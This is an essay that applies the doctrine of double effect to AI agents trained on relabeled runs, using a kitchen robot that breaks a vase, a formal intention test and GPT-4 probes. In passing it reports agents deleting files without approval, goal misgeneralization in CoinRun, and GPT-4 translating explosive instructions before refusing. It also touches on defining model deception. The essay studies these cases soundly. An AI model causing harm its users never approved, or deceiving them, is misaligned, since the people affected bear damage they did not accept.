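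None of these studies compared models trained with and without relabeled runs, so the figures can't show how much of the damage relabeling caused, if any. But declared effects could make relabeling safer. Giving a run a new goal doesn't change whether a tool deleted a file or whether the user approved the deletion, so a program could keep the penalty for unapproved deletions under every new label, or refuse to relabel runs with unapproved deletions as clean successes.

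An agent would still have to apply the lesson to tools it hadn't seen. Kovalenko and Redchych trained models on examples of asking for confirmation. The models then asked when using familiar tools but did so much less often with new ones, apparently because they had linked asking to the tools' names instead of their effects. Adding the declared effects to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

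## Which effects of an act count as intended?

Under the doctrine of double effect, people intend an effect if they aim at it or choose it as a means to their aim. Harm they expect but don't need is a foreseen side effect, and harm they don't expect is an accident. Intended harm is the hardest to justify, but foreseen harm also needs a justification, and people can be at fault for accidents.

### Aquinas on self-defense

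Philosophers usually trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, he wrote that a single act can have one effect that the person intends and another that is "beside the intention". For example, self-defense can save the defender's life and kill the attacker. Aquinas held that the act is lawful if the defender intends only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies.

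Several centuries before Aquinas, Augustine wrote that a private person may not kill to avoid being killed. Aquinas took him to mean only that nobody may intend another person's death as a way of staying alive, so Aquinas already counted a chosen means as intended. He made an exception for people with public authority, such as soldiers, who may intend to kill for the common good. He also held that a defender who uses more force than necessary acts unlawfully, whatever he intends.

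The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests that Aquinas forbade defenders to make killing the goal that guides their actions, because that would lead to more violence than defense requires. On this reading, a man who stabs his attacker to save his own life may not intend to kill him, odd as that may seem. If the attacker drops his knife and runs, a defender who wants to stay alive can stop fighting, but one who wants to kill will chase him.

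### When foreseen harm is permissible

Later Catholic writers turned Aquinas's reasoning into a list of conditions. The following list combines Joseph Mangan's 1949 version with a duty to limit harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as part of any plausible version:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and doesn't intend the harm, either as an end or as a means.
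3. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the harm.
4. The person tries to limit the harm and considers less harmful alternatives.

The usual medical example is a doctor who gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine to relieve pain, expecting it to shorten the patient's life. Defenders of the doctrine say this can be permissible even though giving the same dose in order to kill would be wrong. (The example rests on a medical mistake, since properly adjusted doses of such drugs rarely hasten death.)

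Under the doctrine, causing harm can be wrong even if nobody intended it, though people often read the second condition as enough on its own. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine would act wrongly even if the death was only a side effect, because relief from a passing pain isn't worth a life and safer treatments exist.

Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, argued that people who expect to cause harm must be willing to take extra risks or give up some of the benefit to reduce it. The international rules of war also require armies to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to warn them before an attack if circumstances permit.

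Some intended harms are not wrong. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient intends the amputation as a means, and may regret the disability it causes. The traditional Catholic version of the doctrine of double effect absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means to a good end. Secular versions claim only that a benefit may be large enough to justify a harm as a side effect but too small to justify the same harm as a means.

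### The two bombers

The standard test of the distinction comes from the Second World War. Di Nucci recounts in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that in June 1940 British orders still required pilots to identify and aim at particular targets, but by November pilots were ordered to aim at the centers of cities.

Michael Bratman illustrated this contrast with two imaginary pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside in order to terrify the population and weaken the enemy's war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. He knows that the explosion will kill the children and has worried about it a great deal, but has decided that destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Philosophers usually stipulate that both raids kill the same number of children with the same probability.

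According to Bratman, the commonsense view is that only Terror Bomber intends the deaths. Many philosophers conclude that Strategic Bomber's raid might be permissible while Terror Bomber's is not. This moral judgment may be less common than philosophers assume, since Di Nucci tested for it experimentally and reports finding no evidence of it. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman writes that he was more interested in the psychology than in the moral principle.

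### Three marks of an intention

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends an effect reasons about how to achieve it, rules out conflicting plans, and adjusts their actions to bring it about. These three behaviors distinguish a terror bomber, who intends to kill civilians, from a strategic bomber, who expects to kill civilians but intends only to destroy a military target.

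Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by learning when the school is full and which bombs would destroy it. Strategic Bomber has to solve similar problems about the plant, but he never has to work out how to make sure that the children die. He thinks about them only to decide whether the raid is worth the deaths it would cause or how to reduce their number.

Suppose a colleague proposes dropping leaflets the day before the raid to warn families to leave the area. Terror Bomber has to reject this because an empty school would ruin his plan. Strategic Bomber might reject it too, if the leaflets would alert the plant's defenders, but he has no objection to an empty school.

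Finally, suppose the children move to a building across town an hour before the raid. Terror Bomber changes course to follow them, while Strategic Bomber flies on to the plant. If the enemy had moved the munitions instead, only Strategic Bomber would have changed course.

These marks concern how people plan and what they would do if circumstances changed, so an observer might not see them in a single act. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, describes two pilots who make the same movements and bomb the same military facility, destroying a children's hospital beside it. The first wants to destroy the facility. The second wants to destroy the hospital, and bombs the facility only because that is the best way to cause a large enough explosion. If the hospital had survived, only the second pilot's plan would have failed.

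The third mark is also not conclusive. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He follows each target carefully, but he can't rationally intend to hit each of them, because a person's intentions have to fit together into a plan that could succeed. Guiding one's conduct towards a result therefore shows that one is trying to achieve it, and people usually, but not always, intend what they try to achieve.

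Intending something is also different from expecting it. Bratman might intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home but doubt that he will remember. Strategic Bomber is sure that the children will die, but he doesn't intend it because none of his plans depends on their deaths.

### Accepting a cost without intending it

Bratman argues that people should choose between whole courses of action, including their bad effects, but needn't intend every part of the one they choose. On this view, Strategic Bomber need not have intended the deaths, even though he considered them and chose to go ahead.

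In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom (2015) describes a father who can't both attend a job interview and pick up his child from school. If he decides to attend the interview but treats leaving the child at school as a mere prediction, he hasn't faced his own decision. To settle what to do, he has to accept leaving the child there as a downside of his choice. But accepting this doesn't make it his aim, and he could happily let a neighbor collect the child.

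A person can even welcome a side effect without intending it. In another of Rozeboom's examples, a woman considers asking her supervisor for a day off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices that asking would also distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and she would be glad if it did, but that isn't why she would ask. Rozeboom argues that a person who seriously considers an action has to give it an end, so she provisionally intends to do it for that end if she decides to do it. The other effects can influence her decision without becoming part of what she intends.

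Di Nucci asks where the difference in intention comes from if both bombers have the same goal and the same beliefs. Suppose both believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy, and that neither can happen without the other. Bratman's marks suggest that the difference comes from the plans they adopted. Two people with the same reasons can settle on different plans, and would then respond differently if the children or the munitions moved. But this doesn't explain why Terror Bomber settled on killing the children, and Di Nucci suggests that this choice may be what makes him worse.

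### Civilians who only need to look dead

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that even Terror Bomber needn't intend to kill anyone. To demoralize the enemy, he only needs the civilians to look dead for long enough. If they got up unharmed after the war, his plan would still have worked. Their deaths would then be a side effect, and the doctrine couldn't distinguish him from Strategic Bomber. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether the person intends it.

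Delaney (2006) replies in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* that something has to make the civilians look dead. Terror Bomber could have used holograms or drugs, but he chose to kill the civilians. Killing them is therefore a step in his plan, even if it isn't the last one.

Mark Johnston devised a case that avoids this reply. An enemy inside a fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if the screens show explosions. The attackers bomb the civilians, who die, but the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, because the explosions alone change what the enemy sees.

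Delaney objects to simply adding a rule that anyone who makes a harm appear to have happened, knowing that the method will make it real, counts as intending it. He says this changes the meaning of intention to get the desired verdict. He prefers Philippa Foot's idea that some effects are too close together for a person to intend one and merely foresee the other. In his example, a fat man blocks the air supply to a vault where two safecrackers are trapped. If they plan to cut him into pieces to get air, they can't plausibly say that they don't intend to kill him. The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan similarly notes that we reject the idea that someone can intend to decapitate a person without intending to kill them.

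Delaney admits that nobody has found a precise standard for how close an effect must be to what the agent intends before it counts as intended too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports no clear solution.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether a person deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the person's purpose, rather than whether the person intends the harm. If this involvement harms them, Quinn calls it direct agency and says that it needs a stronger justification than indirect harm. Terror Bomber uses the civilians in this way whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. Strategic Bomber doesn't, because the children's presence doesn't help his plan. Johnston's attackers probably do, if the enemy surrenders because the explosions were over civilians.

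Quinn's version covers more acts than the original, including some that people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to protect others. Defenders of the traditional doctrine say he merely foresees his death, but under Quinn's definition his act is direct agency. A surgeon who performs a risky operation also deliberately involves the patient, and if the patient dies, the operation contributed to the death. Quinn can allow these acts because he doesn't forbid direct agency altogether, but then something other than the distinction between means and side effects has to explain why they are permissible.

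### Judging the person and judging the act

Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged the doctrine even for cases where the intention is clear. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a target, and whose advisers reply that it depends on what he would intend. "What a queer performance this would be!" she wrote, in a passage that McMahan quotes. In her view, the pilot should consider the facts about the war and the likely victims, not his own intentions. If those facts justify the bombing, she thought, it is permissible whatever his reason.

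T. M. Scanlon similarly argued that a bad intention can reveal a fault in how someone decided to act without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Markoč (2016) defends a strict form of this view, on which intentions may show what kind of people we are but are never themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden. For example, a person who saves a drowning stranger only to collect a reward may deserve less praise, but it would be strange to say that he should have let the stranger drown.

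McMahan replies that the doctrine doesn't require people to inspect their intentions before deciding. A conscientious pilot usually works out what he may do before he forms an intention. A pilot who already intends to terrorize civilians can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and Thomson would agree that this reason doesn't justify killing them. McMahan's opponents can answer that a bad reason doesn't rule out an act if there is also a good reason for it.

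Frances Kamm supports the critics by pointing out that the victims suffer the same harm from either pilot. She argues that they have no right to be spared merely because the pilot has the wrong intention. McMahan tests this argument with a case in which an enemy is about to murder someone. A bystander could prevent the murder only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of his own bones, so he is permitted to refuse. He then realizes that the victim's organs could save several other people, and that the murderer might damage them. He therefore shoots the victim in the head himself, even though the recoil breaks his own bones.

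The victim would have died at the same time if the bystander hadn't shot him, yet the shooting still seems wrong. It seems to matter that the bystander killed him instead of letting him die, even though the victim suffered the same harm either way. Kamm and Thomson both accept that killing is often worse than letting die, so McMahan argues that they can't dismiss intention just because it concerns the person acting. His example removes one objection to the doctrine but doesn't show that the doctrine is right.

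McMahan believes that critics of double effect have probably made it a minority view among moral philosophers. He thinks that if some wars that kill innocent people are permissible, these critics still need another way to explain why terrorism is wrong.

Intentions are also an imperfect guide to character. As Bratman noted, Strategic Bomber might have been equally willing to bomb the school if that had been his only option. He doesn't intend to kill children on this raid, but perhaps only because he had a munitions plant to bomb.

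### The chairman and the environment

The doctrine is useful for judging an act only if people can identify what someone intended without first deciding whether the act was wrong. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found evidence that moral judgments influence how people describe side effects. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

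In the harm version, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In the help version, 77 percent said he did not help it intentionally, although he cared just as little about the effect.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70 percent said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Later studies found the same pattern with other stories, cultures and age groups, according to *The Knobe Effect*.

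This could make the doctrine circular. If people call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it, they can't use the intention to explain why the act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a test case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. Readers may say that the person intended the death if the purpose was to spare a rare wildflower, but only foresaw it if the purpose was to save five people, even though the death plays the same part in both plans.

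Researchers disagree about what the answers reveal. Some think the ordinary concept of intentional action has a moral element. Others explain the answers without relying on that concept. For example, people might avoid saying the chairman harmed the environment unintentionally because that would sound like an excuse.

Knobe asked what the chairman did *intentionally*, not what he *intended*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates the difference with a man who earns his living by pumping water into a house. If he keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned, he poisons the residents intentionally, although he intends only to pump water. Bratman likewise didn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew that view after reading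 an early version of Knobe's paper.

By Bratman's marks, the chairman intends neither the harm in one version of the story nor the help in the other. He doesn't work out how to affect the environment, would accept an equally profitable program without that effect, and wouldn't change his plans if the effect failed to appear. People can apply these marks without deciding whether the effect is good or bad, so Knobe's results count more against identifying intentions by instinct than against the distinction itself. The results also fit the doctrine, which doesn't excuse foreseen harm, since participants blamed the chairman heavily for damage he hadn't set out to cause.

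### Accidents

The chairman knew about the damage in advance. If nobody could have predicted it, it would have been an accident, neither intended nor foreseen. Accidents are easy to confuse with harm that is foreseen but unintended, partly because Aquinas called both "beside the intention." He discussed accidents separately in his next article, on killing by chance.

A third pilot bombs a munitions plant without knowing that a school has just opened next door. The children's deaths are not part of his plan either, but he never decided, as Strategic Bomber did, that the raid was worth their lives.

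| Pilot | Needs the deaths for his plan | Expects them | What he has to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror Bomber | Yes | Yes | Using the children's deaths as a means |
| Strategic Bomber | No | Yes | Whether the plant was worth the deaths, and whether he tried to reduce them |
| Third pilot | No | No | Whether he took enough care to find out who was there |

Aquinas held that chance events are not sins in themselves, because sins are voluntary, but that a person can still be guilty of an accidental death if he was doing something unlawful or didn't take enough care. In a traditional story, the biblical figure Lamech killed a man after mistaking him for a wild animal. Lamech didn't intend to kill a man, but Aquinas judged him guilty because he hadn't been careful enough.

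A harm doesn't have to be certain to count as foreseen. If the third pilot had known there was a one in ten chance that children were next door, he would have knowingly risked their lives, and their deaths would not have been a pure accident. He would have to show that destroying the plant was worth that risk and that he had done what he could to reduce it.

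## Does an agent trained on relabeled runs intend its side effects?

Under a leading formal definition of intention, an agent trained on relabeled runs doesn't intend its side effects. Suppose a robot told only to reach the kitchen breaks a vase on the way. It would have taken the same route even if the vase were certain to break anyway, so breaking the vase isn't one of its reasons for taking that route. It would intend the breakage only if a broken vase were part of its current goal or a means to it. But the doctrine of double effect wouldn't excuse the damage, because a robot indifferent to the vase does nothing to protect it.

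### Guaranteeing the effect in advance

Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends an effect if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that effect been guaranteed.

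In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he still would if something else were going to destroy the car. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

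E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as it would be under π]

U is the agent's utility, or how good the result is for the agent, and E is the expected value under the agent's beliefs. Y must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. Without this rule, Bob would count as intending "the money and the destroyed car", since guaranteeing both would also stop him from starting the fire. Y can still contain several outcomes if the agent needed all of them as reasons to act.

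The definition refines one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They first identify what the agent is trying to affect, then count the best result the agent thinks possible as the intended one. For example, a doctor who performs a risky operation is trying to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the best possible result, so the doctor doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it.

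Ward and colleagues object that the earlier definition lets an agent intend something it can't influence. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns its highest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under that definition, the program intends the user to keep "watching" only when the user is asleep, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues' own definition limits an agent's intentions to what it believes its decision can affect.

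Both definitions depend on which alternatives the observer considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man, which stops it before it reaches five others. Under the formal definition, the person intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death too if one variable covers both. The definition therefore doesn't solve the problem of closeness, because whoever builds the model has to decide whether two effects are really one.

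### Testing trained agents

An observer usually can't read an agent's beliefs and utilities from its network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The observer guarantees an outcome and concludes that the agent intended it if the agent then changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent finds the best policy after every change to its surroundings and switches policies only when it gains by switching.

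They applied this test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Some agents had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not explain its behaviour on its own. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the test they intended to get the coin. Both kinds of agent had been rewarded for collecting coins, so an agent needn't intend the outcome that its training rewarded.

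Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to get emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Its advice changed once help was guaranteed, which is evidence that it had intended to make the user seek help.

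In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but it kept trying if the user said "apple" instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". By the test, it intended the first step as a means of getting the user to say "banana".

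In the last example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user already knew how. More likely, the added sentence made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed can change other things that affect its behaviour, so the behavioural test can give false results for any agent that takes written instructions.

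### Applying the test to the vase

For a value learner given the goal "in the kitchen", the short route is worth 0.774 and the long route 0.663. If the vase were certain to break whichever way the robot went, the long route would still be worth 0.663. The robot would have no reason to switch to it, so it doesn't intend the breakage. Relabeling doesn't affect this result, because the values are the same with or without it.

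The result is different if the robot's goal is a full final state that includes a broken vase. The short route breaks the vase half the time, so a robot with correct estimates values that route at 0.387 for this goal. The next table shows the long route's value if various outcomes were guaranteed to match those of the short route.

| Goal | Guaranteed outcome | Short route | Long route | Intended? |
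|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | Vase broken | 0.774 | 0.663 | No |
| In the kitchen | Arrival after five steps | 0.774 | 0.774 | Yes |
| In the kitchen, vase broken | Vase broken | 0.387 | 0.332 | Not enough alone |
| In the kitchen, vase broken | Arrival after five steps | 0.387 | 0 | Not enough alone |
| In the kitchen, vase broken | Both | 0.387 | 0.387 | Yes, both |

Guaranteeing both outcomes would make the robot switch to the long route, but guaranteeing only one would not. If only the breakage is guaranteed, the long route is still slower. The robot therefore intends both outcomes.

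Whether the robot intends a side effect depends on the goal it has when it acts. Relabeling an old trip as "in the kitchen, vase broken" doesn't make the robot aim to break vases on later trips with other goals. However, a user who has to specify a full final state might copy one from an old trip without noticing that it includes a broken vase. The robot would then intend to break the vase even though the user didn't.

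The test also identifies a robot that breaks the vase to clear its path. A causal filter can't distinguish this case from an accident. Suppose the vase blocks the kitchen door, and smashing it takes one of the robot's five steps. If the vase were already broken, the robot would skip the smashing and walk through in four steps, making the trip worth 0.815 instead of 0.774. The robot therefore intends the breakage as a means of getting through the door.

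Harm that an agent doesn't intend can be foreseen or accidental. If the goal map records only location, none of the robot's estimates concern the vase, and the robot is like the pilot who didn't know about the school next to the munitions plant. If the goal map includes the vase, the robot also learns how well the short route serves the goal "vase broken", which amounts to predicting that the vase may break. But it doesn't use that prediction when its only goal is to reach the kitchen.

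Relabeling can make the agent's prediction wrong. A value learner trained only on relabeled runs and told to keep the vase intact expects the short route to be safe. If it breaks the vase, it hasn't knowingly accepted a risk, because it estimated none. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case from philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Relabeling has distorted the learner's expectations without changing its goal.

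### Habits instead of preferences

The first version of the test needs a utility for each alternative, but a pure imitator has no utilities because it only learns how often to take each action. An observer could use the behavioural version instead, for example by fixing the vase to the floor so that it can't break, or by breaking it before the robot sets off.

One problem is that the imitator may never have seen such a scene, so its response will depend on how its network generalizes. It may also copy a coincidence. Suppose the robot happened to take the long route on the few recorded trips where the vase was already broken. When told to go to the kitchen, the imitator might then take the long route whenever it sees a broken vase. By the test, it would have intended to break the vase on its other trips.

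A fairer approach is to let the robot gather new runs in the changed house and train on those. Suppose it still takes the short route in 80 of 100 new runs. The table shows how often it would take the short route under each command after training.

| Command | Ordinary vase | Vase fixed to the floor | Vase already broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| In the kitchen, vase intact | 67% | 80% | No examples |
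| In the kitchen, vase broken | 100% | No examples | 80% |

The robot's behaviour changes only when the command mentions the vase. By the behavioural test, the robot is indifferent to the breakage when the command is "in the kitchen" and intends it when the command is "vase broken". When the command is "vase intact", the robot intends to protect the vase but is bad at protecting it.

But these changes aren't good evidence of preferences. If the vase is already broken, the short route is always the best way to reach the kitchen with a broken vase, yet the imitator goes from always taking it to taking it 80 percent of the time. This makes the imitator slower and gains it nothing, which violates the conditions under which Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention. The change shows that the label no longer favours either route, so the imitator has gone back to its old habit.

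Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents but those trained by supervised learning, which includes copying examples, are not. He says this is because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is for getting later results. Relabeled imitation falls between the two because the network learns by copying, but which actions it copies for a goal depends on where those actions led.

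### Indifferent to the damage

A harm can be unintended and still unjustified. In the kitchen example, taking the short route is a neutral act, and the robot doesn't intend the breakage. But arriving three steps sooner isn't important enough to justify a 50 percent chance of breaking a vase. The doctrine also requires people to limit the harm and consider alternatives, and the robot doesn't take a safe route it already knows.

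The robot passes the test of intention but fails this requirement, both because the vase has no effect on its values. If someone moved the vase, the robot wouldn't follow it, but it wouldn't take one extra step to avoid the vase either. Strategic Bomber did weigh the children's deaths before he decided that destroying the munitions plant was worth them.

A penalty would make the robot weigh the damage. Suppose the robot earns 1 for arriving but loses 0.1 if it has broken the vase. The short route is then worth 0.735, and the robot still takes it. The robot now counts the breakage against the short route but accepts it. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether 0.1 is the right penalty for breaking a vase. The robot switches to the long route once the penalty exceeds about 0.29.

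Criminal law sometimes treats a nearly certain side effect as indirectly intended. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues leave this kind of intention out of their definition. Breaking the vase on a single trip by the short route wouldn't count as indirectly intended, since the vase survives half the time. But if the owner replaces the vase whenever it breaks, a robot that always takes the short route has a 99.9 percent chance of breaking at least one vase in ten trips.

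Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, go further and propose that courts should treat an AI program as if it had intended any reasonably foreseeable result of its actions. They want to hold the people who build and use the programs responsible, and argue that nobody should owe less care because a program has replaced a human worker. On this view, the owner of the vase can ask whether the robot's makers took reasonable precautions, without having to prove anything about the robot's goals.

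*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also looks at the designers, counting an outcome as intended if the algorithm was structured in order to cause it. Designers use relabeling because rewards are rare, so they don't intend broken vases either. They could still be negligent if they knew the goal map left out everything breakable.

### Can a trained agent intend anything?

Ayres and Balkin need a legal presumption because they think that current AI programs have no real intentions. The kitchen robot seems a good example. Training adjusted the numbers in a network until certain actions became more likely in certain states. The robot doesn't deliberate, and a simple value learner has no model of the world for predicting the effects of its actions. On this view, asking whether the robot intended to break the vase makes no more sense than asking whether a falling branch did.

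Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, reply that people also act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. They use a test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, which counts an effect as intended if the person acting would consider the action a failure without it. A value learner can fail in a comparable way, because its reward can fall short of what its value estimates predicted. The kitchen robot gets less reward than expected if it ends up in the laundry, but not if the vase survives.

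Duff's test applies at the moment of action, when the robot's goal was still the laundry. Relabeling the failed trip as a success at reaching the kitchen doesn't change what would have counted as failure at that moment.

Ashton and Franklin concede that an agent without a model of the world can't explain its actions or predict their consequences. They conclude that such an agent may count as intentional only when observers consider it together with the environment it trained in. This fits the imitator's behavior, since its responses made more sense once it could retrain in the changed house.

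Researchers don't agree on a formal definition of intention, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes, and a textbook it cites calls the search for one "the road to hell". If intention requires plans of the kind Bratman described, a simple value learner probably has no intentions. It adjusts its actions to reach a goal, but it doesn't work out the means in advance or rule out conflicting plans. This argument is weaker for language-model agents that write out a plan and follow it, as GPT-4 did with "monkey" and "banana". Even for these agents, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution with words that imply mental states. For example, it recommends calling a model deceptive only if researchers can show that the model represents the truth while stating something false.

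If the objection is right, it also defeats the original worry in its literal form, because an agent with no intentions can't come to believe that it intended whatever happened. The test would still be useful because it identifies which outcomes the agent's choices depend on. An owner who knows that the robot isn't aiming at the vase can protect the vase by moving it, which wouldn't work if the robot's goal were to break it.

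Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, defend a similarly practical view of intention in law. They point out that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and enforce contracts according to what the parties appeared to mean. They argue that courts can likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose while holding people responsible for that conduct.

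### Building double effect into machines

Several researchers have written programs that check whether an action satisfies the doctrine of double effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a formal logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes and intends. The program accepts an action if it isn't forbidden, does enough good overall, and has no harmful effect that the agent intends or uses as a means. To test whether a harm is a means to the good effect, the program deletes every statement about the people or objects involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows.

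The program was tested on two trolley problems. In one, the agent can save two people by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill someone else. The program accepted this, because the two people would also survive if the second track were empty. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a person in front of it. The program rejected this, because without that person the trolley wouldn't stop.

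The program needs information about what the agent intends, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an agent's actions don't always reveal this. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of the cars has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They conclude that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its actions, and that asking it about its intentions relies on its honesty. The behavioural test partly solves this problem, because if an observer took the person out of the road, only the car that likes killing dogs would still steer towards the dog.

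*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the idea to plans with many steps. Its method takes the agent's intentions from an explicit goal and requires a moral value for every action and fact. To test whether a harm is a means, the method removes the harm from different combinations of steps and checks whether the plan still reaches the goal. The number of combinations can double with each additional step that causes the harm, so checking a long plan can take a very long time.

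Suppose we use this method to judge a trip by the short route that is certain to break the vase. Being in the kitchen is worth 2, a broken vase is worth −1, and everything else is worth 0. The method permits the trip because the goal is good, the breakage isn't a means to it, and the total of 1 is positive. The long route has a total of 2, but the method's five conditions don't require choosing a less harmful alternative.

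Now suppose the training program relabels the same trip as "in the kitchen, vase broken". The robot took the same steps, but the trip is forbidden under the method because the goal includes something bad. Relabeling has replaced the goal used to infer the robot's intentions. The next table compares what such a method needs with what a relabeled run provides.

| What the method needs | What a relabeled run provides |
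|---|---|
| The goal the agent was pursuing | A goal the agent achieved |
| A moral value for each action and effect | A reward for reaching the goal |
| A causal model for testing what would happen without the harm | A record of what did happen |

Other systems also depend on people to supply this information. Juno, a program described in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), takes a list of each action's intended consequences as input. It is a new version of HERA, which needs a person to build its causal model in advance. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), an agent that uses HERA can't revise this model when it learns something new or enters a new environment.

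A training program could easily store the commanded goal alongside the achieved one for use in a later check. The moral values and the causal model would have to come from somewhere else, because recorded trips to the kitchen, however many, can't establish how much the vase mattered to its owner.
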